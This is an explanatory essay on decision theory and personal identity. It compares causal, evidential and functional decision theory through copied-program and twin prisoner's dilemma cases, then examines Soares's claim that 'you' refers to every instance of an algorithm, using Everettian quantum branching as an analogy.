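# Does "you" mean one instance of an algorithm or all of them? Copies, choice and apparent action at a distance

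## Algorithms, instances and the reach of a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of its textbook problems assume that the agent is one thing in one place, but some do not. A computer program can run on many machines at once, a good enough predictor can work through a person's reasoning before the person does, and philosophers often imagine exact duplicates of human beings. In all these cases the same reasoning happens more than once and comes out the same way each time, so it is not obvious what "you" refers to in "what should you do?"

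The question in this form comes from a 2021 essay by Joe Carlsmith, who argued that someone with a perfect copy can, in a sense, write on a whiteboard light-years away. In his 2022 notes on the essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that this seems strange only if "you" means a single physical copy.

### One program, two machines

An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any machine or brain that carries it out. An instance is one physical system, at one place and time, that carries out the algorithm. If a laptop in Oslo and a laptop in Lima run the same chess program on the same position, both will play the same move, provided the program uses no random numbers. The laptops are two instances of one algorithm. Destroying the Lima laptop would end one instance without changing the algorithm.

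Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use pocket calculators to make the same point. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both answer 7336 to 6288 + 1048, so anyone who reads one display can be fairly sure of the other, though not certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit. The calculators may also differ in design. They only need to compute the same function (which output goes with which input), and can do so by different steps. The distinction between function and steps doesn't matter for exact copies of a program, but it does for two agents who are built differently and still reason to the same answer.

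Philosophers have older terms for this contrast, "type" and "token". The printed word "banana" has six letters if you count marks on the paper, which are tokens, and three if you count letters of the alphabet, which are types. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, traces the terms to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed that a page may contain twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one word "the". Peirce also called each token an "instance" of its type, and an algorithm is related to its instances in much the same way.

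"You" might be like "word" in Peirce's example, with two acceptable counts. If a person's exact duplicate were put in an identical room, one could say that there are two people or that there is one person twice over. But Liebesman cautions against relying too heavily on this kind of double counting. He imagines a variant of English with separate nouns for word types and word tokens. Its speakers would never notice an ambiguity, but both kinds of thing would still exist. Similarly, a language with two pronouns for "you" would remove the puzzle about the word but leave open which pronoun to use when deliberating. That question is the part of Soares's claim that a decision problem can test.

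### Cause, evidence and three rules of choice

The usual way to score an option is by its expected utility: take each state the world might be in, multiply the value of the resulting outcome by the probability of that state if you choose the option, and add up the products. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, slightly generalised,

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\; U(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

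where A is an act, the S's are the possible states and U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is. Nearly all the disagreement is about the small word "if".

A barometer shows why. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury falls and a storm often follows, but the mercury doesn't affect the weather. The probabilities used here come from a parallel example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), in which two actors fall ill after sharing tainted food. Suppose the pressure drops on one day in ten. On those days the mercury falls with probability 0.8 and a storm comes with probability 0.8, and on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Given the pressure, the mercury and the storm are independent. Storms then come on 17% of days (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), the mercury falls equally often, and both happen on 7.3% of days (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9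 × 0.01). Someone who *sees* the mercury fall should therefore put the chance of a storm at about 43% (0.073 / 0.17), while someone who *lowers* it with a pump should leave the chance at 17%.

The 43% measures evidence, and the 17% measures what would happen under the intervention. The two would differ even if a storm followed every fall of the mercury, because the fall would still not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* lists such non-causal regularities among the problems for any theory that treats causation as just regularity.

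Three rules of choice differ in how they treat such correlations.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause:

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } E\big(V \mid do(\text{Act} = a),\ x\big)$$

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about how things are:

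$$\text{EDT:}\quad \text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } E\big(V \mid \text{Act} = a,\ x\big)$$

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run:

$$\text{FDT:}\quad \text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } E\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = a)\big)$$

V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, E is the average under the agent's probabilities P, and the upright bar means "given". The *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that a variable is set by intervention. In a diagram G, where arrows show what depends on what, one variable is set by hand, everything that can be reached from it along the arrows is recomputed, and the rest is left alone. In CDT the arrows are causal and the variable is the agent's physical act. In FDT the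 variable is the answer that the decision procedure returns, and arrows run from it to everything that computes that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares use Peirce's terms to say that a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*" and an FDT agent on the type.

The observations x sit inside FDT's variable, and this limits how far the intervention goes. A copy that has seen something different is running the algorithm on another input, and its answer is a separate variable. (In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent picks a whole policy, a table of what to do after each possible observation, which ties such copies together again.)

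An invented case illustrates the three rules. One program runs on the machines in Oslo and Lima, with identical inputs, and must print 0 or 1. The same person owns both machines, and the program's only goal is to make the owner money. Each 1 printed costs the owner $3, but the owner receives $10 if both machines print 1. The owner therefore gains $4 if both print 1, loses $3 if only one does, and breaks even if both print 0.

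Under EDT, printing 1 is conclusive evidence that both machines print 1, so the program compares $4 with $0 and prints 1. FDT gives the same two figures because both printouts depend on the same variable. Under CDT, the program assigns a probability *p* to the other machine printing 1 and holds it fixed whatever it prints itself. Printing 1 is then worth 7*p* − 3 and printing 0 is worth −3*p*, so 1 is better only if *p* exceeds 0.3. If the program starts at *p* = 0.2, it and its copy both print 0 and the owner gets nothing. If it starts at 0.9, both print 1 and the owner gets $4. So CDT doesn't always go wrong here, but the result depends on a prior guess about a machine that will print the same thing anyway.

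The smoking lesion is the standard case that separates FDT from EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and not dying of the cancer at $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion doesn't compute anybody's decision, so FDT's diagram has no arrow from the decision to the cancer. Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it.

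FDT requires an agent to reason about what would follow if a program returned a different output. But if a program returns 1 on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, and imagining that it returns 0 is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They also don't know how an agent should work out the diagram G from experience. The arrows are easy to guess for two identical machines but not for two people who think somewhat alike, and FDT's formula can't be used to choose an action until somebody has drawn them.

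### A match without a signal

In these cases, "action at a distance" means a reliable match between my choice and an event that no signal from me could have reached. The event may be too far away for light to reach in time, or it may already have happened, as when a predictor worked out yesterday what I would choose today and filled a box accordingly. The action is only apparent because nothing travels from the choice to the event.

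The word "dependable" excludes matches that are due to luck. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the Parisian buyer had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But if the sum they both compute had a different total, both would display it.

The ordinary explanation of such a match is a shared origin, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this idea into a general principle. He held that if two events occur together more often than expected from their separate probabilities, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. In the second case, the two are independent once the earlier event is known, as the mercury and the storm are once the pressure is known. With copied programs, the earlier event is the copying. Someone wrote the program, took it to Oslo and Lima, and arranged for both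 machines to receive the same input. From then on, what happens in Lima follows from the currents in the Lima machine. Anyone who knew the program and the input could calculate both printouts and would learn nothing about one from looking at the other. No influence travels faster than light or backwards in time, and the match doesn't rely on quantum entanglement, which philosophers often cite as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle.

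A shared origin is enough for a match, but it may not be necessary. If humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe had each discovered arithmetic, their calculators would also give the same answers, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that "causal" is the right word for what explains this. Reichenbach's principle arguably needs an exception here anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the principle notes that two events can be correlated because of a logical relation between them, with no distinctively causal basis.

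The decision theories agree on this physics but disagree about what it means for a chooser. For a causal theorist, my printout is like the mercury and my copy's printout is like the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT applies this to two isolated players who think exactly alike. It calls one player's cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of the other's cooperation but does nothing to produce it. On this view, a good decision aims at good results rather than signs of them. The functional theorist thinks the comparison fails at the common factor, at the top of the diagram. Air pressure doesn't depend on the mercury, and nobody settles it by deliberating, but the common factor behind the two printouts is what this program returns on this input, which the chooser is still working out.

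### Which one am I?

On the instance reading, "you" refers to exactly one instance, whether or not you know which. On the pattern reading, "you" refers to everything that runs your algorithm on the same inputs, so you are in several places at once. A chooser with copies therefore has three possible answers to what "you" refers to: one instance they can identify, one they can't, or all of them.

*I am one instance, and I know which.* My choice reaches whatever this body or machine then causes. What a copy does is at most evidence. This view has a problem with exact copies, though, because if I learn from a label in the room that I am the one in Oslo, the copy in Lima has read a different label and our inputs are no longer the same.

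*I am one instance, and I do not know which.* This is self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which person, place or time in the world is one's own, even if one knows what the world contains. My choice still determines only what one instance causes, but I have to average over the places where I might be.

On the pattern reading, I am all the instances of my algorithm. My choice therefore affects whatever any instance affects, and no influence has to travel between instances, because I am already present at each one. This reading doesn't identify me with the abstract algorithm, which is a type. Types, as Peirce thought of them, have no location and cause nothing, whereas the things that run an algorithm have locations and effects.

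The two machines show how much the answer can matter. The first column below uses the same payoffs as before. In the second, the owner receives $10 for every 1 printed on either machine but pays a $12 fee for a 1 printed in Oslo. Each figure is the payoff from printing 1 minus the payoff from printing 0, calculated according to CDT.

| Who "I" am | $10 only if both print 1, each 1 costs $3 | $10 for each 1, $12 fee in Oslo |
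|---|---|---|
| The Oslo machine, and I know it | 10*p* − 3 | −$2 |
| One of the two, at even odds | 10*p* − 3 | +$4 |
| Both | +$4 | +$8 |

With the Oslo fee, ignorance of location is enough to reverse CDT's advice. An instance that might be in either city averages a loss of $2 and a gain of $10, and prints 1. With the joint prize, ignorance of location doesn't change the advice, because the payoff is the same whichever machine the instance is running on. The pattern reading does change it, because if "my act" is both printouts, even a causal theorist compares $4 with $0.

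But FDT also reached $4 against $0 in that case, without specifying who "I" was. Setting the algorithm's output changes both printouts whether the chooser is one machine or two. So when the pattern reading leads to the better result in a problem, that is weak evidence for the reading if a different decision rule gets the same result with "you" meaning a single instance.

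## Two identical programs in distant rooms

With the machines in Oslo and Lima, a causal agent could still reach the better result if its initial guess about the other machine were optimistic enough. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a case in which no guess would lead a causal agent to the better result.

You are a deterministic program, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. You want money for yourself and don't care about your copies. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and run both of you in simulations with exactly the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard, some markers and two buttons. One button sends $1,000,000 to your copy, and the other gives you $1,000. The rooms are so far apart that neither of you could learn of the other's choice before making your own, even from a signal traveling at the speed of light.

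In the table, the first amount in each cell is yours and the second is the twin's.

| | Twin sends $1,000,000 | Twin takes $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **You send $1,000,000** | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| **You take $1,000** | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. Prisoner's dilemmas between similar players were familiar long before Carlsmith's essay (he cites David Lewis in 1979 and Douglas Hofstadter in 1985). Yudkowsky and Soares use the same four payoffs for an agent and her "psychological twin". Carlsmith's version is cleaner because his players are software, which avoids the question of whether two human brains could behave identically.

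### Why a causal agent takes the thousand

Let *p* be the probability that you give to the twin's sending the million. CDT holds *p* fixed while it compares your two options:

$$E(\text{send}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad E(\text{take}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Taking has an expected value $1,000 higher than sending, whatever the probability *p* that the twin sends. With Carlsmith's figure of 1%, sending is worth $10,000 and taking $11,000. At 50%, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. So a causal agent takes the $1,000, its twin does the same, and each ends up with $1,000 when both could have had $1 million by sending.

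EDT and FDT take the two choices to match, as they did in Oslo and Lima. Both compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and send.

Only two of the four cells can occur. If the program is *f* and both rooms supply the input *x*, then your button and the twin's are both *f*(*x*), so they match whatever *f* is, unless some hardware fails. Carlsmith concludes that if you think "even if the twin sends, I'd do better to take", you have misunderstood your situation.

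He also complains that CDT uses figures nobody should believe. Sending would in fact bring you $1,000,000, so CDT's figure for sending, 1,000,000*p*, is right only if *p* is 1. Taking would bring you $1,000, so its figure for taking is right only if *p* is 0, and no value of *p* makes both figures right.

This kind of mistake can cost money even after the agent has decided to take the $1,000. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) shows this with a side bet in a related problem, and the same bet works for the twins. Suppose a third button takes the $1,000 and also stakes $100 on the twin sending the million, with $500 back if it does. A causal agent that puts *p* at 63% values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it presses the third button. Its twin does the same, so neither sends the million and both leave with $900. A more careful causal agent would foresee its own choice, set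 *p* to 0 and refuse the bet, but it would have to know its decision before making it. And if it tried sending the million once out of curiosity, it would have to replace its predictions.

Yudkowsky states the causal theorist's answer for that related problem. Suppose a stranger reached into your room and pressed "send" for you. The twin, untouched, would still take the thousand, and you would get nothing. So the mixed cells do describe what happens when an outside force changes one act and leaves everything else alone. On the causal view, this is the right way to understand "what if I sent?" But it's hard to see why deliberation should resemble the stranger's intervention, since you are running *f* and the stranger isn't.

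Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends the equivalent of taking the thousand in a version with prison sentences: five years each if both clones confess, one year each if both stay silent, and freedom for a lone confessor while the other serves ten. He thinks that rational clones confess and serve five years, and that this is one of several situations in which it pays to be irrational. He calls FDT's advice here "insane", though he concedes, about a blackmail case, that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He adds that the clones would stay silent without any new decision theory if each cared as much about the other's sentence as about her own. Carlsmith rules this out by stipulating that you don't care about your copies, and the question of whose money counts needs separate cases.

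### Two whiteboards

According to Carlsmith, you can make a sentence appear on your twin's whiteboard by writing it on your own. If the two of you meet afterwards, the twin's board will carry the words you chose. You can also make the twin dance or bang its head against the wall by doing it yourself. Carlsmith calls the whiteboard a kind of portal and the twin your puppet. He then withdraws the puppet comparison, because you are equally the twin's puppet and each of you is free to write whatever you like.

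One reason to call this control, rather than the more cautious "correlation", is how much you can vary your choice. The match doesn't depend on your choosing sensibly or for any particular kind of reason. Even if you act on a whim, the far board still matches yours. Carlsmith observes that the feeling of control is strongest in cases like this and weakens when the match holds only for some ways of choosing.

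The other part is an argument about free will. Carlsmith accepts compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events and the laws of nature determine it. You are a deterministic program, so your code and inputs already fix what your hand will write. A compatibilist still says the writing is up to you, because your hand writes what you decide. But your twin's hand also writes what you decide. If you can control your own hand even though your code is fixed, Carlsmith sees no reason why the fixed code should stop you from controlling your twin's.

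Your deliberation causes your own hand to move, but not the twin's. For a causal theorist, control consists in that causal connection. Carlsmith acknowledges that our everyday notion of agency doesn't include the kind of control he means. His argument shows that determinism is no reason to reject this kind of control, but it leaves open whether control requires causation.

The ordinary word "control" also suggests a one-way relation, like a driver steering a car, whereas you and your twin "control" each other's boards to exactly the same degree. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm that acts through its instances, rather than picturing instances that control one another, because an agent's policy can determine which instances exist as well as what they do.

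Whatever one calls it, this power has two limits.

You can't tell the twin anything it doesn't already know. Carlsmith imagines writing "hello, this is a message from your copy", then stepping back and seeing a message from your copy on your own board. He asks whether the twin wrote it to you, you wrote it to the twin, or you are alone and writing to yourself, and answers that it is all three at once. A reader learns something from a message only if the message depends on something that the writer knows and the reader doesn't, and what you write depends on *f* and *x*, which the twin has too. Suppose you notice smoke and want to warn the twin. If there is smoke in both rooms, the twin has already noticed it. If there is smoke only in yours, you have news to pass on, but the inputs now differ, so nothing guarantees that the word "fire" will appear on the other board.

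Nor can you make the boards differ. Carlsmith offers you ten million dollars to do it and predicts that you'll fail. You might resolve to write the opposite of whatever the twin writes, but then you would have to return something other than *f*(*x*) on input *x*, and *f* can't do that. You might toss a coin, but a coin in the simulated room is part of the input and lands the same way up in both rooms. A truly random source could separate the boards, at the price of giving the programs different inputs. (Carlsmith thinks that the choice of button may stay correlated even then. Imperfect copies raise further questions, though.)

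If each board can hold any one of 1,000 messages, there are a million possible pairs of boards, and you can produce only the 1,000 pairs that match. With the buttons, you can produce two of the four possible pairs. So you can freely choose what both rooms contain, but you can't make them differ.

### Is there a fact about which one you are?

In his notes to Carlsmith, Soares argues that when there are two identical copies, there is no real question about which one is you, because both are. His argument is informal, so the steps below lay it out along with what each step assumes.

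1. *The situation is symmetric.* Both instances have the same thoughts and see the same things. This assumes that the copying is perfect and that the inputs stay identical for as long as the case lasts.
2. *A full physical description of the world contains no mark that singles out one instance as you.* It gives the location and state of each machine and stops there. This assumes that a physical description does without words like "I", "here" and "now".
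3. *So "you" refers to both instances.* This assumes that only such a mark could attach the word to one of them. It also assumes that a word with no reason to pick either instance refers to both, when it might refer to neither or be ambiguous.
4. *So when two bodies move alike, one choice is carried out twice.* This assumes that we count choices by counting choosers, and not by counting the physical processes in which choosing happens.

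Carlsmith's set-up guarantees the symmetry, as far as the programs can detect. An outside observer could tell the instances apart, since one is the original and they are light-years from each other. Soares needs these differences to be irrelevant to who you are. Most people who believe in the pattern reading would grant this, but most of its opponents wouldn't.

A full physical description of a world with only one Joe Carlsmith also lacks a "this is you" mark. Joe can still find himself in it by looking for the person whose surroundings match what he sees, because there is only one match. With the twins there are two, so he can no longer use this method to work out which one he is.

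The step from the missing mark to "both" is the doubtful one. Suppose two parks have identical signs that read "Keep off this lawn". The wording alone doesn't settle which lawn is meant, but each sign refers only to the lawn it stands on. "I" may work in the same way, so that a thought in the Oslo machine is about the Oslo machine because it occurs there. Where a thought occurs is an ordinary physical fact, so if "I" does work this way, Soares could be right that there is no *further* fact about which instance is you and still be wrong that "you" refers to both.

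It is easy to confuse the claim that no physical fact picks me out with the claim that the question "which one am I?" has no answer. The first is about what a description from no particular point of view contains. The second means that somebody who asks the question from their own point of view couldn't answer it rightly or wrongly.

Suppose that one machine is in Oslo and the other is on a distant planet, and that neither program knows where it is. Each writes "I am in Oslo" on its board. On the instance reading, one sentence is true and the other is false, and neither program can tell whether its own is the true one. On the pattern reading, both sentences have the same subject, which is in Oslo and also on the distant planet, so they can't differ in truth. The two readings agree on every physical detail. A defender of the instance reading can therefore accept that no physical description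 singles anyone out and still hold that "Where am I?" has an answer that the program doesn't know. This is self-locating uncertainty, and the case of Dr Evil and his duplicate is about how to assign probabilities under it.

Suppose a label then appears in each room, reading "Oslo" in one and something else in the other. On the instance reading, the program in Oslo learns where it was all along. Soares would say that you were in both places until the labels appeared, and that you then became two people, each of whom can say "me" and mean only one of them. He supports this with an analogy to a quantum coin that nobody has looked at yet. The twin case doesn't decide between these accounts, because everything either program could observe would be the same under both.

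Could the choice of button decide between them? Each cell below gives the recommended act and its advantage over the alternative, in dollars paid to one program.

| | "You" are one instance, known or unknown | "You" are both instances |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | take, by $1,000 | send, by $999,000 |
| EDT | send, by $999,000 | send, by $999,000 |
| FDT | send, by $999,000 | send, by $999,000 |

As with the joint prize in Oslo and Lima, knowing which instance you are makes no difference, and only CDT's advice depends on what "you" means. So the case supports the pattern reading only if you want to keep CDT's rule and also think the million is the right answer.

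Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks CDT is wrong, and he would still cooperate if the two programs could tell themselves apart by the colours of their hats. On the pattern reading, the hats would make them two people with different inputs, so his verdict can't depend on their being one person.

### Yudkowsky's rule for every instance

The idea that you should choose for all your instances at once predates Soares's notes. Yudkowsky arrived at it through a puzzle about two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected the complete physical state of both and trust them, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself. A reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely.

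In a standard causal diagram, the displays count as independent once you know the full starting state of both machines. That would imply a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, so a ticket that pays $100 if this happens would be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it. But you would happily pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168, because one or the other is bound to happen.

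The link between the calculators involves more than a shared origin. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a blog post in which Yudkowsky sketched the theory, contrasts them with two envelopes sent from Earth to Mars and Venus. Opening one envelope can tell you about the other, but not if you fully inspected both before they left. With the calculators, seeing one display can tell you about the other even after a full inspection, because you may still not know the answer to the calculation. An agent with unlimited computing power would already know it, but any other agent needs a way to represent this uncertainty. Yudkowsky does so by adding a variable to the diagram for the result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

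Yudkowsky then treats the agent's own decision as a variable of the same kind. In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent considers each output that its computation might return, works out how good the world would be if the computation returned it, and returns the best one. It does this "in every faithful instantiation of the same computation", so each instance chooses as if for all of them. He distinguishes a computation, such as 678 × 987, which includes its inputs and has one answer, from an algorithm such as "multiply", whose answer depends on its inputs. Carlsmith's twins share a computation because they share their inputs, which the pattern reading also requires.

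In the short version in Yudkowsky's blog post, the rule is to choose *as though* you controlled the output of your computation, including the output of all its other instantiations and simulations. This is a way of calculating and makes no claim about who you are. Yudkowsky also warns against reading his diagram as a picture of an abstract calculation acting on the physical world. The extra variable stands for our uncertainty, which happens to behave much as causes do. Soares's later claim goes beyond the rule because it is about what the word "you" refers to.

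FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares published seven years after the TDT paper, handles the twins in much the same way. The agent thinks that she and her twin are following the same course of reasoning, and she considers how it should conclude. If it favours cooperation, both cooperate and she gets a million. She notes that she would "be personally better off" that way, so she cooperates. She and her twin are two people with separate bank accounts and a function in common. Yudkowsky and Soares say they refer to the common function only to simplify the exposition, and they take no position on what computations ultimately are. An FDT agent can therefore cooperate while thinking of the twin as somebody else.

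FDT's difficulty with imagining a different output from a fixed program also arises here. Only one of the four cells can actually occur, and Carlsmith's two outcomes are possible only as far as the chooser knows. Yudkowsky admits that every agent who deliberates imagines impossible worlds, because its program returns only one of the decisions it imagines. But he distinguishes causal agents, which imagine worlds they could know to be impossible, from timeless agents, which imagine worlds they don't yet know to be impossible. The difference is real for the twins. You can rule out the mixed cells before you start thinking, because they would be impossible whatever program the twins ran, but you can't rule out either matching cell until you have finished thinking and so made your choice.

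Schwarz doubts that anyone can reason properly from an impossible supposition. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, supposing a false value for *f*(*x*) would let you derive both that you get a million and that you get nothing. He suggests instead supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option here", which is possible because there are such agents, even if you turn out not to be one. This seems to be enough for the twins, as long as you also hold fixed that the other program is your copy. If you are the kind of program that sends, so is your copy, and you don't have to imagine that a calculation has a different answer.

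### Where the oddity goes

Soares's notes only partly persuaded Carlsmith. He replied that he expected control at a distance to keep feeling magical, because he identifies with his full self. If a squid-like person ten light-years away ran the same decision algorithm as he does, it would feel to him as if "I" could control "something else" very far away.

However, this reply concerns the squid-person, who shares Carlsmith's decision procedure but not his mind, and so isn't an exact twin. Soares agrees that in such a case the other party isn't you. He would say that one algorithm governs both and that neither controls the other. He reserves the stronger claim, that "you" refers to several places at once, for exact copies, where there is no "something else" to control.

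It seemed magical that my choice could help determine what happens to something that isn't me and that no signal from me can reach. The matching boards themselves were not mysterious. On the pattern reading, the twin is me, so my choice no longer has to determine what happens to something else.

But "you" then refers to a thing with two parts, light-years apart, that cannot communicate. Suppose a fly lands on the far whiteboard but not on yours. The two programs now receive different inputs, so you are in one place where a moment ago you were in two, although nothing around you has changed. A distant event has altered what "you" refers to, and again no signal has passed. Similarly, a man becomes an uncle when his sister gives birth, however far away she is, and nobody looks for a force that travelled from her to him. The oddity that remains is in what "you" refers to, not in the physics.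 That seems a better place for it, because we are used to words that apply to us partly because of events elsewhere.

Soares allows that the disagreement may come down to how we define "you". In that case, he would argue that some concept of "you" works as he describes, and that this concept is the best way to rescue the English word once people can have copies. The first claim is easy to grant, since people can define a word as they like. The second needs more support than the twin case provides. An FDT agent gets the million whichever way she uses the word, but a causal agent gets it only by adopting Soares's usage. Doing so gains that agent $999,000 without changing the rooms, the buttons or the two programs' access to each other.

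## A quantum coin that nobody has looked at yet

Soares uses an example from quantum mechanics to support the idea that "you" refers to both programs until something separates them. Suppose a quantum event decides how a coin lands, and you catch it under your hand. Soares assumes the many-worlds interpretation, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s and in which both results occur. After you look, there will be one successor who saw heads and one who saw tails. Soares thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them you are before you look, because the two haven't separated yet and "you" refers to the one thing that both will grow out of. He guesses that exact physical copies are analogous.

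Soares says the same about a coin with a 99.99999% bias towards heads. He thinks there is still no fact about which successor you already are, so you can't say that you are almost certainly the one who will see heads. He does think there is a fact about the degree to which you will become each successor.

The "degree" comes from the physics. A quantum state is a sum of alternatives, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude. After you look at the coin, the state is

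$$c\,|\text{heads, you see heads}\rangle + \sqrt{1-|c|^2}\;|\text{tails, you see tails}\rangle$$

Each term is a branch. Its weight is the squared size of its amplitude, which is |c|² for heads. The Born rule is to use these weights as probabilities.

A weight is not a count of branches. Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, works out the total weight of the branches in which N repeated measurements give M heads:

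$$\frac{N!}{M!\,(N-M)!}\;|c|^{2M}\,(1-|c|^2)^{N-M}$$

If we toss the coin ten times with |c|² = 0.9 for heads, all 1,024 sequences of heads and tails occur. Only 56 of them contain eight or more heads, but those carry 93% of the weight.

Soares also overstates his case when he says that quantum mechanics more or less forces us to accept his view of "you". Markus Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) lists two consistent alternatives to many worlds for realists about quantum states: de Broglie–Bohm theory and theories in which the state physically collapses. On either, you see one result and have one successor. Even philosophers who accept many worlds disagree about how many people there are before you look.

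### One person, or two who haven't parted

Their disagreement began with a problem about uncertainty. Saunders says that chance shows up in statistics, guides degrees of belief, and goes with not knowing what will happen. A theory with one world and random laws easily accounts for the last of these. But if you know that all the results will occur, it is unclear what is left for you to be unsure of.

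One answer borrows from David Lewis, who wrote about people dividing in two, though not with physics in mind. Lewis thought that a person is a "worm" stretched out through time, and that you-at-noon is only one short stage of it. If somebody divides, there were two worms all along, and they shared their early stages. This avoids the awkward result that both later people are identical to the earlier one and therefore to each other. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, compare this to limbs, since your left and right arms are both parts of you without being the same arm.

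Saunders and Wallace (2007), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, applied this to Everett's branches. They argued that if two people are present before anyone looks at the coin, we can credit them with two sets of thoughts, even though they share one brain. So if you say "I will see heads" while the coin is still covered, you make two statements, one true and one false. Neither speaker knows which branch is theirs, so each is uncertain even if they know all the physics.

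Lewis also distinguished branching worlds, which share an early part, from diverging worlds, which are exactly alike up to some moment but share no part. Even if worlds branch, we can count either one person or two before the split. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) calls the one-person reading "splitting" and the two-person reading "overlap".

| | Bodies before the split | People before the split | "Will I see heads?" |
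|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | one | one, who will divide | no hidden answer |
| Overlap | one | two, sharing a body | an answer for each, unknown to both |
| Divergence | two, exactly alike | two | an answer for each, unknown to both |

Soares's description of the coin fits splitting. Saunders and Wallace claim that sentences have much the same truth conditions whether worlds overlap or diverge, so they think someone who believes in branching can talk about uncertainty like anyone else.

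Their proposal looks a little like bookkeeping. *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2022) points out that only one person-stage exists before the branching, and objects that crediting it with two thoughts doesn't amount to uncertainty. Saunders and Wallace seem to share some of this worry. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) quotes their conclusion that two sets of thoughts are "at least somewhat natural" when a person branches and "entirely natural" when a whole world does.

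Saunders's later defence is more modest. He argues that the mathematics of the theory doesn't settle whether there is room for the right kind of uncertainty. That leaves us a choice of metaphysics, and he thinks we should allow the uncertainty because doing so helps us understand the theory. If the mathematics does leave this open, Soares can't use quantum mechanics to show that "which one am I?" has no answer. An Everettian may accept every equation and still say that two people sit behind the covered coin, each with a future they don't know.

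### From branches to rooms

Carlsmith's twins are two bodies from the start. Of the three readings in the table, they most resemble divergence, where two separate things match for a while and later differ. Soares's remarks about the coin were persuasive because they concerned only one thing until someone looked.

It helps his case that a hand doesn't isolate a coin. Light and air have already struck it, it presses on your palm, and these effects differ very slightly between heads and tails. The differences spread into your body well before you look (physicists call this decoherence). So, on the many-worlds interpretation, there are already two branches when you ask your question, each with a body of yours in it. The two bodies differ in atomic details that don't affect what you think. An ordinary covered coin is therefore much closer to the twins than it first seems.

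But this means Soares can no longer rely on his reason, that the successors had not yet diverged, because their bodies now differ even though their thoughts do not. To conclude that there is still only one "you", he has to assume that sameness of thought is what counts, which is the pattern reading itself. If the coin were perfectly isolated, there would be one body and his reason would hold, but the coin would no longer resemble the two rooms. Either way, the analogy makes the pattern reading easier to picture but gives it little independent support.

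Jones and Müller describe a case with the same stages but no quantum mechanics. A machine duplicates a woman, Freya. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. The machine puts both back to sleep, erases their memories of the rooms, and merges them into a single Freya, who wakes in a third room. Before the duplication there is one body, as with the isolated coin. While the copies are still asleep there are two bodies in the same state, as with the coin under a real hand. We can't say whether "I was in the green room" is true of the final Freya until we have chosen a theory of what a person is.

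Even so, branches and rooms differ in ways that matter to a chooser.

Unlike rooms, branches have weights. Jones and Müller point out that an observer in a quantum experiment can use the Born rule to work out what to expect, while classical physics gives Freya no probability of seeing blue. So nothing about a pair of rooms corresponds to Soares's 99.99999%. Building 9,999,999 blue rooms and one green one would give the same figure, but only as a share of copies. Such a share need not match the weight, since in the ten tosses a small minority of the sequences had nearly all of it.

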